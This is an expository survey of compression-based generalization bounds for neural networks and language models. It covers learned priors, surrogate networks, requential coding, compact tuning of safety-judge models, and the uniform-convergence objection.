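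An architecture can supply useful information in the same way. Lotfi and colleagues compared two networks with about 1.45 million weights each, one of which was rotation-equivariant, meaning that rotating the input image transforms the network's internal signals in a predictable way. The equivariant network was more compressible and had the better bound on a set of 12,000 rotated digits, but it had no advantage on upright digits.

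A similar comparison on CIFAR-10 used networks with about 500,000 weights. A convolutional network had a better bound than a fully connected one, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the positions of the pixels, the convolutional network lost its advantage. The receiver already has the architecture, so the sender doesn't have to encode any regularity built into it. These comparisons seem more informative than the absolute bounds, because the advantage disappeared when the data no longer matched the architecture.

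### Priors learned from part of the data

Training the prior on some of the examples and computing the bound on the rest gives much tighter results. With this method, Lotfi and colleagues obtained bounds of 1.4% for MNIST, 16.6% for CIFAR-10 and 40.9% for ImageNet. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already obtained 1.5% for MNIST and 16.7% for CIFAR-10.

There is a good case for certifying a network with bounds whose prior is trained on part of the data, because the examples held back from the prior can still help train the final network. In 2021, Dziugaite and colleagues showed that training the prior this way can give a tighter bound for one family of PAC-Bayes bounds.

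Lotfi and colleagues object that bounds with data-dependent priors leave the learning in the prior unexplained. This objection applies fully to their own best results of this kind. In all of them, the search chose a subspace of dimension zero, so the final network was the one that defined the prior. For CIFAR-10, they used 80% of the training images to build the prior, and the remaining 10,000 served as an ordinary test set.

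They propose a simple check for other bounds with learned priors: apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to the prior network's errors on held-out examples, and compare the two bounds. If the more elaborate bound isn't clearly tighter, its KL term gives no insight into learning. The earlier bounds they checked failed this test, and in some cases the direct bound was tighter.

More recent experiments by Bazinet and colleagues show the same pattern. They pretrained a CIFAR-10 network on half of the training set and then trained a compressed adjustment to it. Even after an extensive search, the best bound came with an adjustment of only 0.03 kilobytes, which barely improved the pretrained network, if at all. The objection seems right. The fall from 58.2% to 16.6% on CIFAR-10 doesn't help explain why a short code should exist, because the 16.6% bound doesn't depend on the prior network having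 one. A learned prior would be more informative if the network improved a lot after the prior was fixed and needed few bits to do so.

### From the compressed network to the original

None of the compression bounds above covers an uncompressed network. Arora and colleagues pointed out this limitation in their own work. They checked that the original and compressed networks gave similar outputs on the training images, but to cover the original they would have needed to show the same for new images.

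*Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura, 2019) proves theorems that close this gap under certain conditions. The gap is hard to close because the original network f and its compressed version g may agree on the training images by luck. The obvious way to rule this out requires a term for the complexity of every network that f might have been, which brings back the problem that compression was supposed to solve.

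Suzuki and colleagues solve this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random plus and minus signs on n inputs. A class that can match almost any pattern of signs can also overfit. They measure this complexity only for the differences f − g that are small on average, rather than for all possible networks. This restricted class is much less able to match random signs. They then add the complexity of the compressed networks, which is small by assumption.

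The theorems require bounded inputs and outputs, and a loss that changes no faster than the network's output. To get concrete rates, Suzuki and colleagues also assume that the singular values of each weight matrix fall off quickly, which makes the matrix close to low rank. The effective number of weights then grows roughly in proportion to the width of the layers rather than its square. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler framework that extends Arora and colleagues' bounds to the original network. Neither result has produced a useful percentage bound on the error. Bazinet and colleagues note that Suzuki and colleagues' bound contains universal constants that nobody can compute. Extending Arora and colleagues' bounds to the original network does not by itself make them smaller.

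Bazinet and colleagues instead take the bound for a simpler network and add a limit on how often the two networks disagree, measured on unlabelled images. In their February 2026 experiments, they trained separate networks, which they call surrogates, to serve as the simpler networks. They calculated the limit from the exact binomial distribution, which gives a tighter result than Hoeffding's inequality.

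For MNIST, the original network had a test error of 0.50%. The surrogate's error was at most 2.45%, and the resulting guarantee for the original was 3.45%. For CIFAR-10, the original, a convolutional network called ResNet18, had a test error of 5.84%. The surrogate had a test error of 14.95% and a bound of 20.15%, and the guarantee for the original was 35.06%. A bound based on the sizes of the CIFAR-10 network's weights was about 4 × 10^21%.

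This method penalizes an original network that is more accurate than its surrogate. Each image that the original gets right and the surrogate gets wrong counts twice, as an error and as a disagreement. On CIFAR-10, the two error rates differ by about 9 percentage points, so the networks must disagree on at least 9% of images. Even with unlimited data, the bound on the original's error could not have been below about 24%.

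The tightest guarantees came from a method that does not compress the weights. Bazinet and colleagues trained a surrogate on a random subset of the labelled images and tested it on the rest, which gave error bounds of 1.79% for MNIST and 17.36% for CIFAR-10. The surrogate would be unnecessary if the images used to measure its disagreement with the original network also had labels. About 9,000 labelled images, the number set aside for CIFAR-10, would be enough to certify an error of around 6.4% for the original network directly, so the method is useful mainly when labels are expensive.

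The surrogates certified by compression also relied on pretraining, using 20% of the training set for MNIST and 50% for CIFAR-10, so their guarantees are open to the same objection as other learned priors. One could instead use the CIFAR-10 network that Lotfi and colleagues compressed with a prior fixed in advance. If that network misclassifies about a third of new images, it must disagree with ResNet18 on at least 27% of them. Adding this disagreement to the compressed network's error bound of 58.2% gives a bound of about 85% for ResNet18, barely better than the 90% error rate of random guessing.

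## How tight are the bounds for language models, and do larger models need longer codes?

The Occam bound doesn't apply directly to a language model's usual loss, because the loss has no upper limit and the tokens in a text depend on each other. Whole documents are closer to independent, but according to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents.

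The first non-vacuous bounds, in 2023, covered only heavily compressed models that generated poor text. By 2026, the best bounds covered much better models, whose code lengths grow more slowly than the number of weights.

### Documents as examples

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, limit the loss by mixing a uniform guess into the prediction for every token:

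p(token) = (1 − α) × p_model(token) + α/V

The loss then varies within a range of log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α) bits, where V is the vocabulary size and α is the weight given to the uniform guess. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and α = 0.1, the range is 18.8 bits, and a token the model predicts with certainty takes 0.15 bits instead of none. A smaller α reduces this overhead but widens the range. Uniform guessing takes log₂ V bits per token, which is 15.6 here, so any bound above 15.6 is vacuous.

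To get independent examples, Lotfi and colleagues treated each document as one example, with a loss equal to its average bits per token. Their dataset, OpenWebText, has more than nine billion tokens, or about nine million examples if the average document has 1,000 tokens. Limiting the gap to 5 bits per token then requires a code of at most 1.8 million bits. For a model with 100 million weights, this is 0.018 bits per weight, far less than rounding the weights can achieve.

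Lotfi and colleagues obtained these code lengths with SubLoRA, which combines two ways of restricting training. The first is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which engineers normally use to fine-tune a trained model. LoRA freezes a weight matrix and learns only a low-rank correction to it. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns and a correction of rank 4, training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of about a million. Lotfi and colleagues started from random weights and trained the whole model this way. The second restriction is the subspace coding they had used for image classifiers, which they applied to the numbers in the corrections.

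LoRA alone gave a vacuous bound on the rate of wrong next-token predictions, and models trained with only the subspace restriction fitted the text badly. Together, the two restrictions gave non-vacuous bounds on the error rate and the bits per token for models of several sizes, the largest with more than 800 million weights. Larger models had better bounds. But the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text, so we learn little from the bounds about the models people use.

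### Tokens as examples

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the number of documents with the much larger number of tokens. The model's loss on each token may differ from its expected loss if that token were redrawn from the same source with the earlier text held fixed. This difference is zero on average, whatever the earlier text, so the running total of the differences is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings from a series of fair bets. Azuma's inequality limits this total much as Hoeffding's inequality limits a sum of independent terms. The result has the form of the Occam bound, multiplied by the range of the loss, with the number of tokens in place of n.

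With this many examples, ordinary rounding is enough to give a non-vacuous bound. Lotfi and colleagues obtained such bounds for Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights, rounded to 2, 3 or 4 bits each, on Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the formula limits the gap to about 3.6 bits per token for 70 billion weights at 2 bits each, and to about 1.2 bits for 7 billion. Uniform guessing takes about 15 bits per token. Models with smaller files generally had better bounds, although some larger models had better bounds than smaller ones of a different design.

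The guarantee is narrower than the one for documents because it covers only new next tokens after contexts that occurred in the training text. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the context usually leaves the next token far from determined. In their measurements, Llama 2's predictions were still spread over many tokens after 768 tokens of context, so a model couldn't do well on newly drawn tokens just by memorizing what came next in the training text. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 99% correlation with the models' perplexity on other datasets. That correlation is weak support, since GPT-2 comes in only four sizes and almost anything that improves steadily with size would correlate with perplexity.

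As they compressed a model into shorter codes, it lost memorized facts from its training text faster than it lost the ability to recognize structured patterns.

### Twenty tokens per weight

With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model trains on fewer tokens. The best balance is roughly 20 training tokens per weight, and researchers call models trained at this ratio compute-optimal. If the number of weights N and the number of tokens D both double, a file that stores each weight in b bits still has the same number of bits per training token. A bound based on the file's size therefore does not seem to explain why larger models should have smaller generalization gaps.

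*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) addresses this with a bound in which some terms do shrink. Its main quantity is the complexity per token, which is the length of the code divided by the number of training tokens. In nats, which are about 1.44 bits each, this is

C = (N/D) × b × ln 2 + a negligible term

With high probability, the expected loss of the rounded and smoothed model is at most

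training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap

The training loss is that of the original model, and the quantization gap is the increase caused by rounding. The term √(2C) is the amount added for smoothing. Σ measures how much the model's actual losses vary around its predicted losses, where the predicted loss for each context is the average loss the model would have if its own probabilities were correct. The proof uses this prediction because the true expected loss is unknown.

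Measuring this variation tightens the bound. Azuma's inequality assumes the worst possible variation at every token, which gives a term proportional to √C times the full range of the loss. When actual losses vary little, the new inequality replaces this with a term proportional to C. For 3-bit weights and a vocabulary of 50,000, C is about 1/9. The new bound allows a gap of about 1.8 nats, including 0.1 for rounding, while Azuma's term alone would be about 3.1 nats with α = 0.1. For comparison, the training loss is around 2 nats, and uniform guessing has a loss of 11 nats.

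The experiments used snapshots of the Pythia models taken after about 20 training tokens per weight and rounded to 4 bits with GPTQ. The largest model, with 12 billion weights, was left out because it did not round properly. Both the loss variation and the quantization gap fell as models grew. But with 4 bits per weight, C ln V and √(2C) add up to about 2 nats at every size. Most of the allowed gap therefore stays the same, and the bound improves mainly because the training loss and the two smaller terms fall.

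The main terms would shrink only if larger models needed fewer bits per weight. The paper estimates the information in a model by its regret, which is the prequential code length minus the code length of the training text under the final model. Across the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights. It exceeded the size of the 4-bit file for every model, but would fall below it at around 20 billion weights.

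The subtraction doesn't prove that the model has a short code. Proving this by subtraction would require a lower limit on how many bits the text takes when the receiver has the model, but the model's training loss gives only an upper limit, because a better code for the text might exist. The estimate could therefore be too small, and Qiu and colleagues treat it as a heuristic.

### Sending only what the teacher adds

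In July 2026, Qiu and colleagues replaced the heuristic with an actual code, requential coding. It uses two models, a student that Bob will receive and a teacher that he never sees:

1. Alice and Bob start with the same untrained student, the same training procedure and the same random seed. Alice also has a teacher, which she trains on real text.
2. The seed and the student's current predictions define a numbered list of candidate batches of text, all drawn from the student's own distribution. Alice and Bob can each generate any entry on the list.
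3. Alice picks an entry using a random rule that gives the chosen batch the same distribution as a batch written by the teacher. She sends Bob its number.
4. Bob generates that batch, and both of them train their copies of the student on it. The copies stay identical. Alice then trains the teacher on more real text, and they repeat the process from step 2.

A small example shows why the numbers are short. Suppose the student gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, while the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 3/4. Alice goes down the list until she accepts a candidate, accepting every "yes" and one "no" in three. She therefore accepts two thirds of the candidates she considers, and three quarters of those are "yes", which matches the teacher's probability. On average she stops after 1.5 candidates. Sending a particular answer drawn from the teacher would take 0.81 bits, but the KL divergence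 between teacher and student is 0.19 bits. If the two models gave the same probabilities, Alice could always take the first candidate.

The efficient versions of this procedure get close to the KL divergence. With Qₜ for the teacher and Pₜ for the student at step t, the expected length of the whole message is at most

Σ [KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ)) + 5.21]

For a batch of 1,000 independent yes-or-no answers like the one above, the limit is 209 bits, compared with 811 bits to send a particular batch drawn from the teacher. The last two terms matter less as batches grow.

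Unlike a prequential code, a requential code doesn't have to reproduce the real training text. It only has to produce a batch that the teacher could have generated, and it uses bits only where the teacher and student differ. Qiu and colleagues compared datasets of five billion tokens each. Random strings and simple repetitions gave short requential codes, images gave longer ones and text gave the longest. Prequential code lengths were similar for random strings, images and text.

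Alice can shorten the message by keeping the teacher only slightly ahead of the student. Qiu and colleagues averaged the teacher's weights over recent training steps to remove noise that the student would otherwise copy. They also reset the teacher to a copy of the student from time to time and trained it on real data until its loss returned to its earlier level. Bob's student is not updated during this retraining, so the retraining adds nothing to the message.

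Tests of the method used models with 100 million weights, each trained on two billion tokens of web text, individual characters or image pixels. For every dataset, the requential code was shorter than 400 million bits, the size of the weights at 4 bits each. That is less than 0.2 bits per training token. The prequential codes were longer than 3.2 billion bits, the size of the raw 32-bit weights. Even the regret was well above the length of the requential code.

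### Longer in total, shorter per weight

Whether a larger model needs a longer code depends on what one holds fixed. Qiu and colleagues first fixed the loss, using the smallest model's final loss as the target for the others. On web text, with models of up to a billion weights, larger models reached the target with shorter codes, eventually far below one bit per weight. Larger models learn more from each token, so they reach the same loss in fewer training steps and add fewer bits to the code.

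Ensembles gave a similar result. Qiu and colleagues trained up to eight models of 77 million weights each on the same stream of text generated by a teacher model, then averaged their predictions. Larger ensembles needed fewer bits to reach the loss of a single model, even though they had up to eight times as many weights.

If each model instead trains on 20 tokens per weight, the total code grows with model size, but more slowly than the number of weights. The code takes up near one bit per weight, and this rate falls as a power law once the smallest models are excluded. With a vocabulary of 50,257 and Σ = 0.3, going from 4 bits per weight to 1 lowers the limit on the gap from about 2.1 nats per token to 0.7. Qiu and colleagues' bounds were tighter than those for a hypothetical 4-bit file that lost no accuracy, and they improved as the models grew. For a character-level model with 247 million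 weights, the gap was guaranteed to be at most 0.26 nats. The gap is easier to limit for characters because their vocabulary has only 96 symbols.

If the power law continued indefinitely, C would approach zero, and so would the guaranteed gap. The models with measured codes have at most about a billion weights, so applying the power law to the largest models of 2026 requires a long extrapolation. The guarantee also applies only to contexts from the training text.

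Qiu and colleagues used the same code to study repeated data by training a model for several passes over 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the complexity terms soon rose faster than the loss fell, and the bound was best after about one pass. They interpreted this as a prediction of gradual overfitting. But the turning point partly follows from how the bound is constructed, because the code can only get longer with more training while the number of distinct tokens stays the same. The bound would also get worse for a model that had stopped improving and was not memorizing anything, as long as its teacher and student still differed.

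### What the short code leaves open

The guarantee covers only the student. A model trained in the usual way can only be the teacher, and the student is an imperfect copy of it. The disagreement method of Bazinet and colleagues could extend a guarantee on error rates from a compressed model to the original. They have applied it to GPT-2 and DistilBERT models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative.

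Sending a large model this way is impractical because the search for a suitable candidate takes around 2^KL attempts. At one bit per weight and 20 tokens per weight, a batch of 524,288 tokens has a KL divergence of about 26,000 bits, so Alice would have to try about 2^26,000 candidates. Splitting the batch into small blocks makes the search faster but lengthens the code. Qiu and colleagues instead simulate the process by drawing each batch directly from the teacher and adding up the KL terms, which takes about 2.3 times as much computing as ordinary training. This is enough for a generalization bound because the proof requires only that a short code exists. They also show that the actual message would almost certainly be close to the expected length. In one run with 100 million weights, the estimated deviation was below 1% by the end of training.

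The length is still only an upper bound on the student's complexity, because it includes bits sent early in training that a better code might omit if later training erases their effect on the student.

Bob decodes a model by training it, so he does more computing for a larger one. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for some of the larger models' advantage, and suggest that a small model might also have a shorter code if a large model helped to encode its training data. The results therefore show that large models can have short descriptions, but not that small models with the same loss must have longer ones.

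### Coding only the change to a finished model

The tightest percentages come from a much easier problem, in which Bob already has a pretrained model and Alice needs to send only the change that adapts it to a new task. As with pretrained image classifiers, the guarantee doesn't account for what the model learned beforehand, and the examples used to compute the bound must not have been in the pretraining data.

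In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) adapted models that judge whether another model's responses are safe. Their most compact method, LoRA-GT, can adapt each layer with a single trainable number. That number controls how far the layer's weights move in a fixed direction, which Bob can rebuild from the original weights and a random seed. At 2 bits, the number has three possible values, which move the weights forwards, backwards or not at all.

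For a judge with eight billion weights in 32 layers, these choices take 64 bits. A 16-bit scale shared by all layers brings the total to 80 bits, while a separate scale for each layer would bring it to 576. The seed and the record of settings add a little more. The table gives the results for Qwen3Guard-8B, one of the five judges tested. The bounds hold with 95% probability.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Test error, standard LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Bound, LoRA-GT |
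|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9.7% | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.1% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

Standard LoRA was more accurate in every row, but all its bounds were vacuous. On BeaverTails, its codes took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. The best precision for LoRA-GT depended on the amount of data. On average, 2-bit numbers gave better bounds on the two small datasets and 4-bit numbers on the two large ones, where extra bits loosen the bound less and rounding errors matter more.

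Each bound covers the judge's error rate on new prompts and responses from the same source as the labelled examples. It no longer applies if the monitored model, its settings or the kind of prompts it receives change. On small datasets, an ordinary test on held-out examples can give a much tighter guarantee. If someone tested the standard LoRA judge for Egida on 200 further labelled examples and found the same 9.7% error, Hoeffding's inequality would give a guarantee of about 18%, half the 36% for LoRA-GT. Lamb and colleagues point out that such tests use up labelled data, which is often scarce, and don't show how the complexity of the adaptation affects generalization.

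Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, avoid writing down the change to the weights. Their method, BBoxER, repeatedly proposes a modified model, compares it with earlier ones on the whole training set, and keeps only the result of the comparison. With two possible results each, b comparisons can lead to at most 2^b final models, so for a training set of s examples, the probability of a gap of ε or more is at most

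2 × 2^b × exp(−2sε²)

The models were tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 7,473 training examples. With 150 comparisons, the bound limits the gap between a tuned model's accuracy on the training examples and on new problems of the same kind to 8.5 percentage points, with a 5% chance of failure. Over five runs with 150 comparisons each, average test accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.9% for Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and from 55.0% to 55.2% for Llama 3.1-8B. The bound's margin is wider than either gain, so it can't establish that tuning helped, and the evidence for that comes from the test problems.

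A quantized model's behaviour depends on both its weights and how coarsely the computer rounds the signals between layers. In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) treat the weights and rounding rules together as one implementation. They add the prior probabilities of implementations that have the same loss on every input. In a toy example with nine binary weights and two rounding rules, each of the 1,024 equally likely implementations takes 10 bits to name. Three of them make the same predictions, so their shared behaviour has a probability of 3/1,024 and takes 8.4 bits to name.

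For six small language models with four layers, this saved 1,400 to 3,200 bits and gave bounds of 0.60 to 0.66 bits per predicted token, which is 0.01 to 0.03 bits tighter than the bounds from the compressed codes alone. Eamaz and Soltanalian drew the 530,000 examples at random from a fixed, finite collection of text passages, so the bounds apply to the average loss over that collection rather than over text in general.

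Their main results for larger models are guarantees about edits to the weights. In OLMoE-1B-7B, which has seven billion weights, they identified 27,550 weights in the output layer whose signs can be flipped in any combination with little risk of changing the model's predictions. On a new passage, the probability that any such combination changes one of the eight predictions they checked is at most 0.22% under one setting and 0.26% under another. This guarantee only compares the edited model with the unedited one, so it would hold even if both predicted the text badly.

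## Do compression bounds explain why networks generalize?

People who only want to know how well a network will do on new data rarely need a compression bound. If a digit classifier gets 0.5% of 10,000 held-out images wrong, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true error rate below about 1.7% with 95% probability. Lotfi and colleagues' compression bound for MNIST, using a code fixed in advance, is 11.6%. Researchers reuse held-out examples to compare models, but this loosens the guarantee only a little. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) considers picking the best of 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples. If the list of models is fixed in advance, the true error will exceed the measured error by less than 3.4 percentage points with more than 99% probability.

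The argument for compression bounds is that they explain why a network does well on new data, namely because it is simple, whereas a held-out test gives no explanation. Zhou and colleagues accept that such bounds are usually far too loose to measure the gap between training and test error, and present theirs as qualitative evidence that compressibility matters. If it does, networks that generalize should have shorter codes than networks that don't.

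### Networks fitted to random labels

In the best-known comparison, from 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and co-workers gave training images random labels and found that standard image classifiers could still reach perfect training accuracy. The same architecture can therefore either generalize or memorize, depending on the labels. This was a problem for older theories based on the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. The VC dimension depends only on what the models could fit, so it is the same for real and random labels. As Wilson recounts, Zhang's team proposed that a measure cannot be a good explanation of generalization if it is the same in both cases.

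Code length passes this test. Zhou and colleagues trained 56-layer classifiers on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, randomizing a different share of the labels for each. Every network fitted its labels perfectly, and removing half its weights barely reduced training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. With further pruning, accuracy fell faster for networks trained with a larger share of random labels. It is less surprising that the networks tolerated losing half their weights when the remaining information is measured in bits. A network of this design has about 850,000 weights, so just listing which half remain takes about 850,000 bits, while 40,000 random labels contain only 133,000 bits.

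Lotfi and colleagues used their random-subspace method to train networks on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels. Every error bound was 100%, because networks with few subspace coordinates couldn't fit the labels, and networks with enough coordinates to fit them took more bits to encode than the training data.

Blier and Ollivier trained a small MNIST network to minimize its variational code length. With true labels, the total fell below the 199,000 bits that the labels take without a model. With random labels, it settled at about 199,000 bits, and the weights held no information. The same network memorizes random labels under ordinary training, so this result shows that memorizing saves no bits overall, though it doesn't measure the code length of a network that has memorized them. True labels are far more compressible, since Blier and Ollivier's prequential code encodes the MNIST labels in only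 4,100 bits.

The result for random labels was never in doubt, because a network that has memorized them almost never has a short code. Zhou and colleagues prove that the more a training method overfits on average, the longer the average description of its networks must be. If a network does better on its training examples than on new ones, its mistakes help distinguish the two, so it must carry information about the training set. The result for real labels is the informative one, because no theorem requires a network that fits them to have a short code.

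### A shared preference for simplicity

Wilson, like Goldblum and colleagues, explains the short codes by arguing that real data and neural networks favour the same simple patterns. Both start from a "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert proved in 1996. Every learning method gets 50% of the unseen labels right when its accuracy is averaged over every possible way of labelling a set of inputs yes or no. But almost all of those labellings are as incompressible as coin tosses. If real labels are mostly compressible, a method that prefers simple labellings can do well on many different problems.

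The evidence that real labels are simple comes from using trained networks to compress them. Goldblum and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a range of tabular datasets. On most of the tabular datasets, the labels took far fewer bits than they would without a model. This evidence is somewhat circular, because a network can compress only the labels it can predict. It shows that the problems networks solve are simple, but not how many real problems are like that.

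Three experiments support the claim that networks are biased toward simple solutions. In the first, Goldblum and colleagues turned rows of tabular data, such as records of airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on them. Convolutional networks are designed for pictures, where neighbouring pixels are related, and that assumption doesn't help with these images. The networks still predicted well, and the compression bounds were close to their test errors.

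The second experiment tested GPT-3, a family of language models, on sequences of whole numbers generated by short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more than the smallest did. But GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of human text and may have learned this preference from that text.

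The third experiment avoids that problem by using GPT-2 models with random weights. Goldblum and colleagues had the models generate sequences of ten binary symbols, and defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. For example, 0101010101 repeats the block 01, so its complexity is 2. Simple sequences appeared exponentially more often than complex ones, so the models had some bias toward simplicity before training.

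But repetition is a very narrow kind of simplicity. A short program with a seed can generate a million labels that look like coin tosses. Their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, but we would expect them to be as hard for a network to learn as real coin tosses. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that transformers do a limited amount of computation per input, so they can't run many simple algorithms. The shared preference must therefore be for some narrower class of regularities, and the experiments give only a rough idea of what belongs to it.

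The origin of the preference is also unclear. Wilson illustrates the general idea with a polynomial, Σ wⱼxʲ, whose training loss includes the penalty

Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1

The penalty is larger for higher powers of x, so the fit uses them only where lower powers fail. With this penalty, a polynomial of order 150 gives a reasonable curve for structured data and can also pass through every point of pure noise. A model can therefore have a strong bias toward simplicity and still be able to fit random labels.

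Ordinary neural network training includes no such penalty. Many researchers have instead credited the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small batch of examples. But when Lotfi and colleagues computed every update from the full training set, their bounds barely changed, from 11.6% to 11.2% on MNIST and from 74.7% to 75.3% for one CIFAR-10 network. Wilson also cites experiments in which researchers guessed weights at random until the training loss was low. The resulting networks generalized about as well as those from stochastic training, which suggests that simple solutions take up most of the low-loss region of weight space. Wilson thinks their share grows with the size of the network, but considers it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias toward simplicity. A compression bound doesn't help answer that question, because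 it takes the existence of a short code as given.

### The uniform-convergence objection

Most generalization bounds rely on uniform convergence, a guarantee that the training error and the true error are close for every model in some class at once. The Occam bound gives a similar guarantee but allows a different gap between the two errors for each model. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) argues that this whole approach can fail even when a network generalizes well.

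They first measured how some existing bounds change with the number of training examples, m. For five-layer MNIST networks updated on one example at a time, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), while bounds based on the sizes of the weights grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would reduce the test error by a factor of about 2.7 and increase the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds scaled better with m when the batches were larger.

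Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a case in which uniform convergence provably fails. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which reveal its label y (+1 or −1), and D noise coordinates drawn from a bell curve. A linear classifier starts with its weights at zero and takes one training step on m examples. Its weights for the noise coordinates then equal the sum of each example's noise multiplied by that example's label.

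The signal contributes 4y to the classifier's output for any input. A training example's own noise adds about 32y, for a total of around 36y. A new example's noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(m/D), which is about 1 if D is 1,000 times m. At that ratio, the signal nearly always outweighs the noise, so the classifier gets only about four in 100,000 new inputs wrong.

Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set changes the classifier's output on each example to about 4y − 32y = −28y, so it gets every example wrong. Because the bell curve is symmetric, this reversed set was just as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform guarantee can exclude a small share of the possible training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier, so it can't exclude each classifier's own reversed set. The guarantee must therefore allow a gap of nearly 100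 percentage points between the error on a sample and the true error.

Nagarajan and Kolter found something similar in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained in the standard way. It learned to tell points on one sphere from points on a slightly larger one, and its test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them.

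This doesn't contradict the classical theorem that a problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability and still fail to explain why a particular algorithm generalizes on a particular distribution.

The reversed set makes the classifier look worse than it is, but a generalization bound only needs to rule out classifiers that look better than they are. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem wouldn't apply to a purely one-sided bound. However, they show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which people usually state in one-sided form, are also nearly vacuous in their examples.

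Compression bounds can avoid the problem by covering a different classifier. Setting all the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with only a few weights, a short code and a small test error. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that this classifier has a useful bound, but deny that the bound fully explains why the original works. Their theorem shows that no argument from uniform convergence can extend the bound to the original. Bazinet and colleagues' method could extend it by checking how often the two classifiers disagree on new inputs, but this would only certify that the original has a small test error, not explain why. The noise weights are harmless because, in so many dimensions, the noise in a new example hardly overlaps with the noise in the training examples, which has nothing to do with description length.

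Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks combine a simple overall pattern with many tiny fluctuations, which compression may remove. If they are right, compression bounds explain the pattern but not why the fluctuations are harmless. Wilson replies that networks trained in a random subspace often perform nearly as well as ordinary ones, so the bounds often describe networks worth using. This seems less true of the networks with the shortest codes. The CIFAR-10 network with the 58.2% bound probably misclassifies about a third of its training images, while an ordinary network misclassifies about 6% of new images.

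### Do complexity measures predict the gap?

A good explanation should also predict which of two networks has the smaller generalization gap. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 complexity measures with the generalization of more than 10,000 convolutional networks, trained while systematically varying common settings. Some measures failed surprisingly, while others looked promising.

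*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) applied a stricter standard to 24 measures derived from those. It looked at each measure's worst conditions as well as its average, because a measure that ranks networks correctly under 19 sets of conditions and backwards under a twentieth has an excellent average score but also a counterexample to it as an explanation. Across 1,600,000 ranking evaluations, no measure was reliable under all conditions, though some were quite reliable in 90% of the conditions on one of the two datasets.

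Many of these measures depend on the sizes of the weights or the sharpness of the minimum, so their failures aren't direct evidence against code length. The regret that Yang and colleagues measured is closer to a code length, and it correlated strongly with the generalization gap. But a correlation is also an average, and they tested only one family of image classifiers.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that a bound that depends only on the training set, the trained network and the class of possible networks can't be tight in every case when the class is large enough relative to the data. A network that fits all its training labels has a true error of zero if the labels follow the network's rule, but 50% if they were coin tosses that it memorized. The bound is the same in both cases, so it can't be close to the true error in both. According to the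 paper, this arguably applies to some compression bounds.

The Occam bound is consistent with this result because it is loose for any network with a long codeword, even one that generalizes perfectly. If the network has a short codeword, the second world is very unlikely, because there are few such networks and coin tosses would almost never match any of them. A bound can be tight in general only under an assumption about the data or the training algorithm. One such assumption is that real data and networks tend towards the same simple patterns, and this seems to explain more of why networks generalize than the bound does.

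### Cause or common cause?

Even a perfect correlation between short codes and small generalization gaps wouldn't show that one causes the other. To test for causation, we can change the code and see whether the gap changes. Adding meaningless digits to the weights lengthens their exact code without changing the gap, so the length of that code can't determine generalization. The length of the shortest code for any network that behaves the same way is a better candidate.

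Capping the code length during training limits the generalization gap. A network with a 3,000-bit code cannot memorize 60,000 random digit labels, however it is trained. Here the cap itself seems to prevent overfitting, although it may also stop the network from learning the real pattern.

Ordinary training has no such limit, and a common cause seems more likely there. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels, the networks no longer had short codes or generalized, because the labels had no pattern to learn. In this view, regular data and a learner suited to its patterns produce both the short code and the small generalization gap. The bound then explains why the two go together, since a network with a short code cannot easily overfit.

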